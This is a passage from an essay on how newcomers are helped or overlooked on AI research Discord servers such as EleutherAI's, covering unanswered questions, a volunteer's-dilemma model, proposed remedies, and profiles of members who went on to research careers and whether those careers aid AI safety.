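Readers may also respond to who is asking. Brooke's *Trouble in programmer's paradise* examined gender bias in 11 years of Stack Overflow activity, inferring gender from usernames. A related preprint, *Trouble in Programmer's Paradise* (2021), reports that visible femininity lowers other users' assessments of a person's technical expertise, and that gender influences whose questions get answered by whom. These findings don't show that women get fewer answers in total, but they do give women a reason to choose a name that doesn't reveal their gender. This is easy on Discord, but it prevents other women from seeing that they are there.

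People with low standing can still get replies. Jurgens, McCorriston and Ruths (2017) studied nearly half a million users of a fitness platform over five years and found that lower-status users still received responses to requests they made in groups. But members of a fitness group can probably answer most of each other's requests. When only three people on a server understand a question, getting an answer depends heavily on whether those three are willing to reply to a stranger.

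### Why many potential helpers can mean no help

A newcomer who asks a question on a server with a hundred experts may get no answer, because each expert, unlike a single mentor, can assume that someone else will reply. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. The volunteer's dilemma, a simple model from game theory, shows how a question can go unanswered even when every expert would like her to have an answer.

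Suppose that n experts could answer her question. Each values her getting an answer at b, whoever writes it, and writing it would cost them c, which is less than b. An expert who answers ends up with b − c. An expert who stays silent gets b, unless all the others stay silent too. If each of them stays silent with probability q, answering and staying silent are equally attractive when

b − c = b × (1 − qⁿ⁻¹), which means qⁿ⁻¹ = c/b.

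The chance that nobody answers is therefore qⁿ, or c/b raised to the power n/(n − 1).

If the effort of answering a question is 30% of what the answer is worth, the question goes unanswered 9% of the time with two experts, 26% with ten, and nearly 30% with a hundred. Each expert's chance of answering falls from 70% in a group of two to about 1% in a group of a hundred. Someone with a single mentor always gets an answer, because the mentor can't leave the question to anyone else. Easy questions go unanswered much less often. If the effort is only 5% of what the answer is worth, a hundred experts leave about 5% of questions unanswered.

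In the model, everyone has to decide at the same moment whether to reply, but real experts can wait to see whether somebody else does. Waiting does little harm in a forum, where the question stays in place. In a busy chat channel, the question scrolls out of sight while they wait and may never get an answer.

The measurements from newsgroups don't fit the model well. In both experiments by Burke and colleagues, messages got more replies in busier groups, with increases of 42% and 64% respectively for each standard deviation of traffic. More traffic doesn't necessarily mean more experts, but a crowd clearly didn't stop people from helping. Newsgroup messages also stayed in their threads, and requests such as one for chicken recipes were easy to answer. Diffusion of responsibility is therefore most plausible for hard questions in fast-moving channels, such as a request to check somebody's surprising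 result.

A mentor who expects to hear from a student every week will notice when she goes quiet, but on a server where most members never post, nobody notices one more silent member. Even so, a mentor may be too busy to ask what is wrong, and a student with no other adviser then has nobody to turn to.

### Replies that a newcomer can't use

Suppose the student with the dead features gets only one reply, "BOS norms, mask and resample." This is good advice, and it means she should leave out the first token of each text and restart the inactive features. She could ask for an explanation, but she has already asked one question in front of hundreds of people and may not want to show that she didn't understand the answer. Any study of response rates would still count her as helped.

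Gunness writes that experts and newcomers on research servers often misunderstand each other, and that it can be hard to tell what a newcomer means, especially when a chatbot helped write the message. People who write in a second language probably suffer most from this, and using a chatbot to help with their English may only make readers suspicious. *Talk to me* found that simpler language gets more replies, which is mildly encouraging for them because it suggests that readers don't expect elaborate prose.

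If the student and the expert live in distant time zones, each clarifying question can delay the answer by a day. After three such questions, people in the channel are discussing something else and the expert may have forgotten the problem. There seem to be no good measurements of how many people leave research servers because of language or time zones, so it is hard to say how serious either problem is.

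Some advice costs money to follow. "Train it for ten times as long" is useless to somebody with an old laptop, even if it would be a reasonable suggestion for somebody with a university's computers. Gunness says that the research servers can point members to computing resources. But EleutherAI's members normally need promising early results before they ask for a share of the group's computers, so a newcomer who can't afford the first experiments may never be able to ask.

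Newcomers may also reject a useful reply. According to Gunness, people new to research often don't realize that a hundred hours of work can come to nothing, and they take criticism of the work as criticism of themselves. If an expert tells them in one line that a result comes from a bug, they may hear only that they don't belong, even though the reply may save them a month of work.

Kindness alone doesn't seem to teach people much, either. On the bargain site, the notice made comments more numerous and more positive, but the newcomers' later posts were no better. Pethig and colleagues think a likely reason is that the comments contained little knowledge about the task. The notice had told readers that they could just say thank you. A research server that asked its members only to be more welcoming might likewise keep newcomers longer without making them better researchers.

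### Helped but never invited in

Burke and colleagues describe newcomers to a newsgroup as claiming membership, which existing members can grant. A newsgroup's main activity is conversation, so a reply is a form of acceptance because it lets the newcomer take part. Burke and colleagues compare this to how a manager may show confidence in a new employee by encouraging them to take on an important project. A research community's main activity is research, so a newcomer who gets a friendly answer is still not taking part in it.

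Even an expert who gladly explains dead features may have no task to hand over. If they do, they have to describe it, check the work and decide what to do if the newcomer disappears. Writing a good task description takes effort, and the person it is written for may never turn up, which is probably why bad descriptions, the last problem on Gunness's list, are so common.

Newcomers and project leaders can also wait for each other. Gunness says that most people on these servers are in the US, but that many people in India want to help. He also says that people would generally rather apply for something formal, such as a fellowship, than casually help with somebody's code. A project leader who expects people to volunteer may take silence for lack of interest, while newcomers may take it to mean that there are no openings. Gunness, who is not from the US, adds that in many poorer communities people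 learn some programming and stop there, partly because nobody around them knows that research is a possible next step.

Unpaid work favours people with time to spare. Gunness points out that even a dead-end job pays, while most of these projects don't, and that people with such a job may have no time for research when they get home. A student with 30 free hours a week would finish a 60-hour task in two weeks, while someone with six free hours a week would need ten weeks. By then the project leader may have done it. A leader who gives the next task to the most reliable volunteer will tend to choose the student again, without intending to exclude anyone.

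Gunness advises organizers to design a community around the people who stay active, because so many others drop out. This makes sense for an organizer with a few hours a week. But someone who has never had a task hasn't had much chance to be active, and the advice would make it easier to overlook them.

### What communities can do

The most direct remedy for unanswered questions is to make one person responsible for them. If each question has its own thread, a volunteer can look once a day for threads without a reply and answer them or ask a particular expert to. On Usenet, a day was long enough to wait, since Burke and colleagues report that 96% of the opening messages that ever got a reply got one within 24 hours. If newcomers' messages followed the same pattern, one still unanswered after a day had only about a 6% chance of getting a reply later. Chat is faster, so a volunteer there could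 step in sooner. A rota would spread the work, as long as everyone knew whose turn it was.

A separate place for beginners can work if experienced people go there. Wikipedia has the Teahouse, a forum where new editors can ask experienced ones questions. *Investigating Social Interaction Factors for Newcomer Retention in Wikipedia Teahouse* cites earlier work that found the Teahouse helped to keep newcomers. On an AI server, the difficulty would be finding experienced people to answer questions.

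Labelling newcomers takes less effort and has the best causal evidence behind it. Given the results from the bargain site, a research server should probably ask for something more useful than thanks, such as one concrete thing to try next. Readers who are tired of chatbot-written theories might also use the label to decide which messages to skip, a risk that Pethig and colleagues had less reason to worry about.

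Mentors can also help people avoid asking a poor question. *We Don't Do That Here* reports that people engage more with question-and-answer sites when mentors edit their questions with them. This would suit a newcomer who has a real problem but doesn't know which details an expert needs. Editing a question with someone takes more time than answering a well-written one, but a member who is only slightly more experienced could do it.

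People who never ask need a different kind of help, since nobody knows who they are. Seeing somebody similar take part may encourage them. In *Someone Like Me*, Ford, Harkins and Parnin found signs that women on Stack Overflow became more active when other women were present in a thread. This fits the story of the fan who began to write after discovering a Korean author. Ghosh and Aragon also recommend giving people a place to add notes about how they made something, as fan fiction authors do above or below a chapter. A researcher could do the same with a finished project by describing the wrong turns and embarrassing bugs. Ghosh and Aragon caution that their recommendations may work only in communities built like the ones they studied, but such a note takes little effort and can reach lurkers without pressing them to speak.

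To bring people into projects, Gunness suggests a public list of who is doing what and who wants to help, a board of open tasks, and weekly check-ins. These ideas are sensible, but their results haven't been measured. Two studies of Wikipedia that Pethig and colleagues describe suggest which might help most. Students who edited articles as a class assignment were twice as likely as other newcomers to continue, and their edits were better. An interactive game that guided newcomers through tasks was popular but had no discernible effect on what they did afterwards. The students may have differed from other newcomers in other ways, and they had a teacher and a deadline. But a structured programme such as SOAR also provides both, and weekly check-ins provide a little of the same structure.

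A newcomer can sometimes get further by writing to one person. Over about three months, eight people privately messaged Gunness for help, apparently because Gunness seemed knowledgeable on the servers. Most got links and explanations, and one got help co-writing a paper. Eight people is a tiny sample, and those who write to a stranger are bolder than most. A server could make it easier for shyer newcomers to ask for help by naming a member each week whom anyone may message.

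## Contributors who went on to research careers

Newcomers who give up are hard to trace, but those who succeed write papers and appear on staff lists. Several people from EleutherAI and the Mechanistic Interpretability Discord now do research for a living, and some of them credit the community. But others founded the community they came from, or already had much of what they needed for a research career when they joined.

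| Person | How they came to the community | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Leo Gao | Co-founded EleutherAI, 2020 | OpenAI's interpretability team (late 2025) |
| Sid Black | Co-founded EleutherAI, 2020 | UK AI Security Institute (mid-2026) |
| Stella Biderman | A friend introduced her, 2020 | Executive Director of EleutherAI (2026) |
| Shivanshu Purohit | Heard about EleutherAI on another server, 2020 | Machine-learning engineer (2021) |
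| Nora Belrose | A friend told her about a research channel, 2022 | Head of Interpretability at EleutherAI (2026) |
| Hailey Schoelkopf | Met members through BigScience, 2022 | Anthropic (April 2026) |
| Alice Rigg | Moderated the Mechanistic Interpretability Discord | MATS fellow (paper published 2025) |
| Charles R. W. | Took part in SOAR, 2025 | MATS fellow (after August 2025) |

### Founders and early leaders

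EleutherAI names Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao as its founders. They aren't examples of newcomers trained by an established community, because there wasn't one yet. Leahy had free TPUs because of earlier work with GPT-2, but to train a large model on them, the founders had to learn an obscure extension of Google's TensorFlow software, whose documentation EleutherAI remembers as a "kafkaesque nightmare". They learned by solving problems that few people outside large companies had faced, so hardly anyone on the server could have taught them.

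Gao was the first author of the paper on the Pile and of the group's program for testing language models. In 2022 he joined OpenAI to continue the alignment research he had already begun. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Achyuta Rajaram and colleagues trained language models in which most connections are zero, so that people can more easily trace how a model carries out a task. Gao led the project and gave Rajaram technical mentorship throughout, while another colleague managed Rajaram. An open server like the one Gao helped found can't promise this kind of long-term individual guidance.

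Black was the first author of the paper on GPT-NeoX-20B and then co-founded Conjecture with Leahy. According to MATS's short biography, *Sid Black*, he later joined the UK government's AI institute to build tests of what AI agents can do on their own. By mid-2026 Black was posting research from the institute's Model Transparency team with Joseph Bloom, who had answered many newcomers' questions about sparse autoencoders.

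Biderman joined EleutherAI within months of its founding and later led its recovery. She was a mathematician in what she called a "depressive funk" when a friend introduced her to the group, hoping its people and ideas would interest her. According to EleutherAI, by 2022 companies that build language models had offered her jobs, but she didn't think it would be right to stop working on open-source AI. Counting only the members whom companies hired would leave her out, although the offers show how much these companies valued her work.

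These careers are poor evidence of what a newcomer gains by joining, because people who can start or rescue a research group would probably have done well elsewhere.

### People who arrived later

Shivanshu Purohit is the closest example of a newcomer who learned on the server. He heard about EleutherAI in August 2020, during a paper discussion on another Discord server. He was annoyed at not having access to GPT-3 and curious how a group of volunteers could hope to replicate it. At first he only watched. A year later he was a machine-learning engineer, and wrote that his understanding of deep learning had grown vastly and that he had found his "first stable employment in no small part thanks to the friends" he had made there. He co-authored GPT-NeoX-20B, and EleutherAI credits his and Hailey Schoelkopf's hard work for finishing Pythia. He didn't say what he had studied before or which job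 he had found, and he is not among EleutherAI's current staff.

Nora Belrose came to EleutherAI because a friend had told her about a research channel, apparently the one Biderman had opened for Pythia. The friend couldn't have told her about it if Biderman had kept the project private. Belrose took over the unfinished tuned lens project. At the end of 2022, she wrote that she definitely couldn't have done her work since joining without EleutherAI's computing power and volunteers. She didn't thank the group for teaching her to do research, and she may already have known how. She now heads its interpretability team, according to EleutherAI's *Staff* page.

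Hailey Schoelkopf had the fastest start. According to her résumé (Schoelkopf, 2024), she began working at EleutherAI in September 2022, during the last year of a degree in computer science and mathematics at Yale. That December, EleutherAI released the first Pythia models. She had co-led the project and trained the models on up to 256 specialized chips at once. But she had nearly finished a computer science degree, unlike the quick starters Phang and colleagues had in mind.

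She then became one of the lead maintainers of the testing program whose first author was Gao. Schoelkopf says that by the summer of 2024 she was giving talks about it and had taught a tutorial on evaluating language models at ICML, a major machine-learning conference. The acknowledgements of a Princeton University leaderboard for AI agents list her affiliation as Anthropic but give no job title.

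Alice Rigg's best-documented contribution was organizing. According to *Applications w/ Alice Rigg*, an announcement of a podcast interview, Rigg moderated the Mechanistic Interpretability Discord and led its weekly reading group. Rigg also became a MATS fellow and co-wrote *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2025) with Lee Sharkey, who supervised the 2023 sparse autoencoder project. The paper studies a simplified version of a standard part of a language model. The simplification lets researchers work out what that part computes from its weights, without running it on examples. MATS names Rigg as one of two fellows behind the work. Running a reading group that invites authors is a good way to meet senior researchers, but it is unclear whether Rigg met Sharkey that way or only through MATS.

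Charles R. W. went from SOAR to a theory-heavy MATS project. In a testimonial published by EleutherAI, he wrote that SOAR had probably made the difference between looking like an aspiring machine-learning researcher with plenty of mathematics and looking like a "physicist bandwagoning to AI". He presumably learned from the program too, but the benefit he describes is in how he looked to the people choosing fellows. Another participant, Ayesha Imran, who co-wrote the workshop paper on reducing false statements by language models, thanked the mentors for both help with the foundations of research and a foot in the door.

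Cunningham and Riggs, who led the sparse autoencoder work, are less clear examples because Cunningham also took part in MATS and Riggs had a grant. If either later got a research job, nobody could say how much the server had contributed.

### From contribution to a job

A community could help people get jobs by teaching them skills employers want or by giving them a chance to do work employers can inspect. They could also meet colleagues who will recommend them, or hear about openings.

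Wes Brown gave one of the fullest accounts of the first route. He already knew how to make large groups of computers work together. While looking for an alternative to existing AI storytelling programs, he tried one of EleutherAI's early models on a small Nvidia computer. This led him to Anlatan, a company whose storytelling service used EleutherAI's models, and Anlatan's work led to an invitation to help with the network of the cluster that trained GPT-NeoX-20B. He described this as a career shift into machine-learning infrastructure. The community let him apply an old skill to a new subject, as it did for Prester with JavaScript, so a newcomer who has only an interest in AI can't easily follow them.

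An employer could have learned a lot about Schoelkopf's work before speaking to her by downloading the Pythia models, reading her changes to the testing program and watching her tutorial, all of which were public. Somebody who had spent the same two years inside a company might have had little to show. But neither she nor Anthropic has explained why it hired her. Only Charles R. W. reports that a record of participation made a difference, and he was applying for a fellowship, not a job.

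Purohit reports that friends helped, but doesn't say how. They may have recommended him, told him about an opening or encouraged him to apply. The most direct help of this kind was at Conjecture, where former collaborators became employers. Most of its founders and early staff came from EleutherAI, and they didn't need references for people they had worked with for a year or more. This was very useful to people the founders already knew, but didn't help lurkers.

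None of these people describes hearing about a particular vacancy on a server. Rigg, who talked on the podcast Into AI Safety about applying to research and mentorship programmes, comes closest to showing how such information spreads. A newcomer who has never met a researcher may not know that these programmes exist, but would almost certainly learn of them by reading a busy channel for a few months.

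### Twenty hires out of how many?

How effective EleutherAI looks as a route into research jobs depends on which members are counted. Suppose 20 people had got research jobs through it. That would be about 0.1% of the more than 22,000 server members a commenter reported in early 2023, but about 10% of the more than 200 members EleutherAI now reports as active each month. The 20 hires are invented for illustration, and the two membership figures are more than three years apart.

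The share of contributors who were hired depends heavily on how long people stay, which EleutherAI hasn't published. Neither 22,000 nor 200 is the right denominator, because the 22,000 probably include many abandoned accounts, and the 200 are the people active in a single month, while the hires would have built up over years. If 200 people are active at any time and each stays for six months on average, about 2,000 people pass through in five years (200 × 60 ÷ 6), and 20 hires are 1% of them. If they stay for two years on average, only 500 people pass through, and the rate is 4%.

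A programme with a fixed intake avoids this difficulty. The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an interview with a MATS director, puts the number of MATS alumni at about 446. Someone could look up all of them and report what each is doing. The interviewer's summary, that they work at nearly every AI safety organization one can name, is less informative because it could be true even if each organization had hired only one of them.

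Even an accurate percentage wouldn't show how many of those people would have become researchers without the community.

### Who would have succeeded anyway

Some contributors already had research careers when they joined. In EleutherAI's profile *Naomi Saphra*, Saphra describes a doctorate, a research post at New York University and a fellowship at Harvard. She contributes because EleutherAI publishes unusually complete records of how it trains its models, which she needs for her research on training. She is a good example of what the group offers established researchers, but it would be a mistake to credit the group with her career.

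Selection is harder to see with less famous people. Suppose 1,000 people join a server that has no effect on anybody's career. Only 50 of them have the ability and persistence to become researchers, and all 50 do. Such people also tend to stay, so 40 of the 50 remain active, along with 160 of the other 950. Of the 200 who stay, 40 (20%) become researchers, compared with 10 (1.25%) of the 800 who leave. People who stay are therefore 16 times as likely to become researchers, even though the server had no effect on their careers.

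One member, a self-described novice who wrote under the name Gabriel Syme, called EleutherAI "the best 'great filter' for AI research". Syme meant it as praise and also mentioned talking directly to experts, which may well teach a novice something. But it is very hard to tell from outside whether a server teaches its members or only sorts them by the ability they already have.

Looking for successful contributors through papers, staff lists and the testimonials that EleutherAI collects introduces survivorship bias, because only people who lasted are counted. Selection can also leave out people who succeeded elsewhere. Ben Wang released GPT-J, one of EleutherAI's early language models, and later left for OpenAI. A study that measured success by how long people stayed on the server would count him as a dropout.

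Studies of other online communities mostly measure whether newcomers stay and what they contribute. Neither the Apache study of code review nor the study of the bargain site's notice tracked participants' later jobs.

The bargain site at least gives a sense of how small a real effect might be. The notice there raised newcomers' chances of posting another deal by a tenth. If 2% of a server's newcomers would become researchers without any help, and help raised their chances by the same proportion, the share would rise to 2.2%, or two more researchers for every thousand newcomers. That could be well worth the effort of answering questions, but nobody would notice it by looking around the server. The effect on careers may also be quite different from the effect on posts about bargains.

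#### What a fair comparison would need

A fair study would start with everyone who posted a first message in a given year and record their education, programming experience and free time at that point. It would follow all of them for several years, including those who left, and compare them with similar people who never joined. The comparison might still be unfair, because people who join are probably keener than people who don't, and keenness is hard to measure.

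Drawing lots for places in a programme such as SOAR would solve that problem, but the study would be too small to detect a modest effect. Suppose 10% of the applicants who lose the draw get research jobs within a few years, and the programme raises this to 15%. A study would need about 680 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. With 70 in each group, roughly the most that SOAR advertised in 2026, the programme would have to raise the share from 10% to about 28% for the study to have the same chance.

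Gao has made a similar point about anecdotes. In comments posted as leogao, he described asking people at a machine-learning conference whether they knew what AGI (artificial general intelligence) stood for. He calculated that he needed to ask about 400 people each year to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of ten percentage points in the share who knew, and wrote that with ten people "it is nearly impossible to say anything whatsoever".

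Researchers could more easily test whether an early answer matters by using chance differences in when newcomers post. Some post a question while the one person who can answer it is online, and others post an hour after that person has gone offline. Among newcomers in the same time zone who ask similar questions, this difference is close to random, so comparing what the two groups did over the next year would show whether the early answer had an effect. EleutherAI's public archive would supply the questions and replies, but researchers would have to ask the newcomers whether they got jobs.

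Without such studies, the personal accounts are better evidence that the group changed the direction of people's careers than that it made them more successful. Schoelkopf would very probably have found a good job with a Yale degree in computer science, but it's much less obvious that she would have specialized in evaluating language models. Brown already had a valuable profession and might not have moved into machine learning otherwise. Purohit wrote that the group's interest in alignment led him to focus on AI safety for the first time. Belrose's case is different because she says she couldn't have done the research at all without the group.

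### Whether these careers help AI safety

If the communities mainly change what people work on, their effect on AI safety depends on what people move into. Gao, Black, Belrose and Rigg have all gone into safety or interpretability research. Wang went to OpenAI to work on language models in general. Schoelkopf's interests in 2024 included rigorous evaluation, but also faster training and more reliable scaling, both of which would help a company build more capable models.

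People who think AI is developing too fast have reason to consider some of these careers harmful. In its first-year retrospective, EleutherAI called alignment one of the most important problems of our lifetime, if not the most important. Yet companies hired many of the volunteers who had learned to train large models there. On this view, a community that produces one safety researcher and three engineers who speed up AI development may do more harm than good, whatever its members intended.

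The opposite view is that the skills are mostly the same, and that safety research needs people who have them. Gao's team, for example, had to train its sparse models from scratch, using far more compute than ordinary models need. An engineer who has spent a year among people arguing about alignment may also be more careful, or may move into safety later. If OpenAI hadn't hired Wang, it would presumably have hired somebody else.

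That last argument applies to safety jobs too. If Black had not gone to the UK institute, it would have hired somebody else. But fewer people both want to do safety research and know how to train a large model, so the gap between Black and his replacement would probably have been larger than the gap between Wang and Wang's replacement.

Some careers are hard to classify. Louis Castricato finished a research project on learning from human preferences in one of EleutherAI's channels, and in 2022 founded CarperAI to develop open tools for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Within eight months CarperAI had 13 full-time staff. RLHF serves a goal of alignment research, but it also makes a model easier to sell. Similarly, a developer can use the same test from the program Schoelkopf maintained to advertise a model or to find out what it can do.

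Interpretability may have the same problem if understanding a model helps companies build a stronger one. Gao doubts that the effect is large. He thinks someone who wanted more efficient models would gain far more by putting the same effort into ordinary capabilities research. He works for a company that sells models and is defending his own field, but his reason is fair. He expects that the understanding needed for efficiency differs in kind from the understanding needed to predict how a model will behave in new situations.

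For AI safety, the number of members who found jobs in AI is a poor measure of success, and sorting them by employer would be little better. Gao and Wang both went from EleutherAI to OpenAI in the same period, but Gao went to continue his alignment research and Wang to work on language models.
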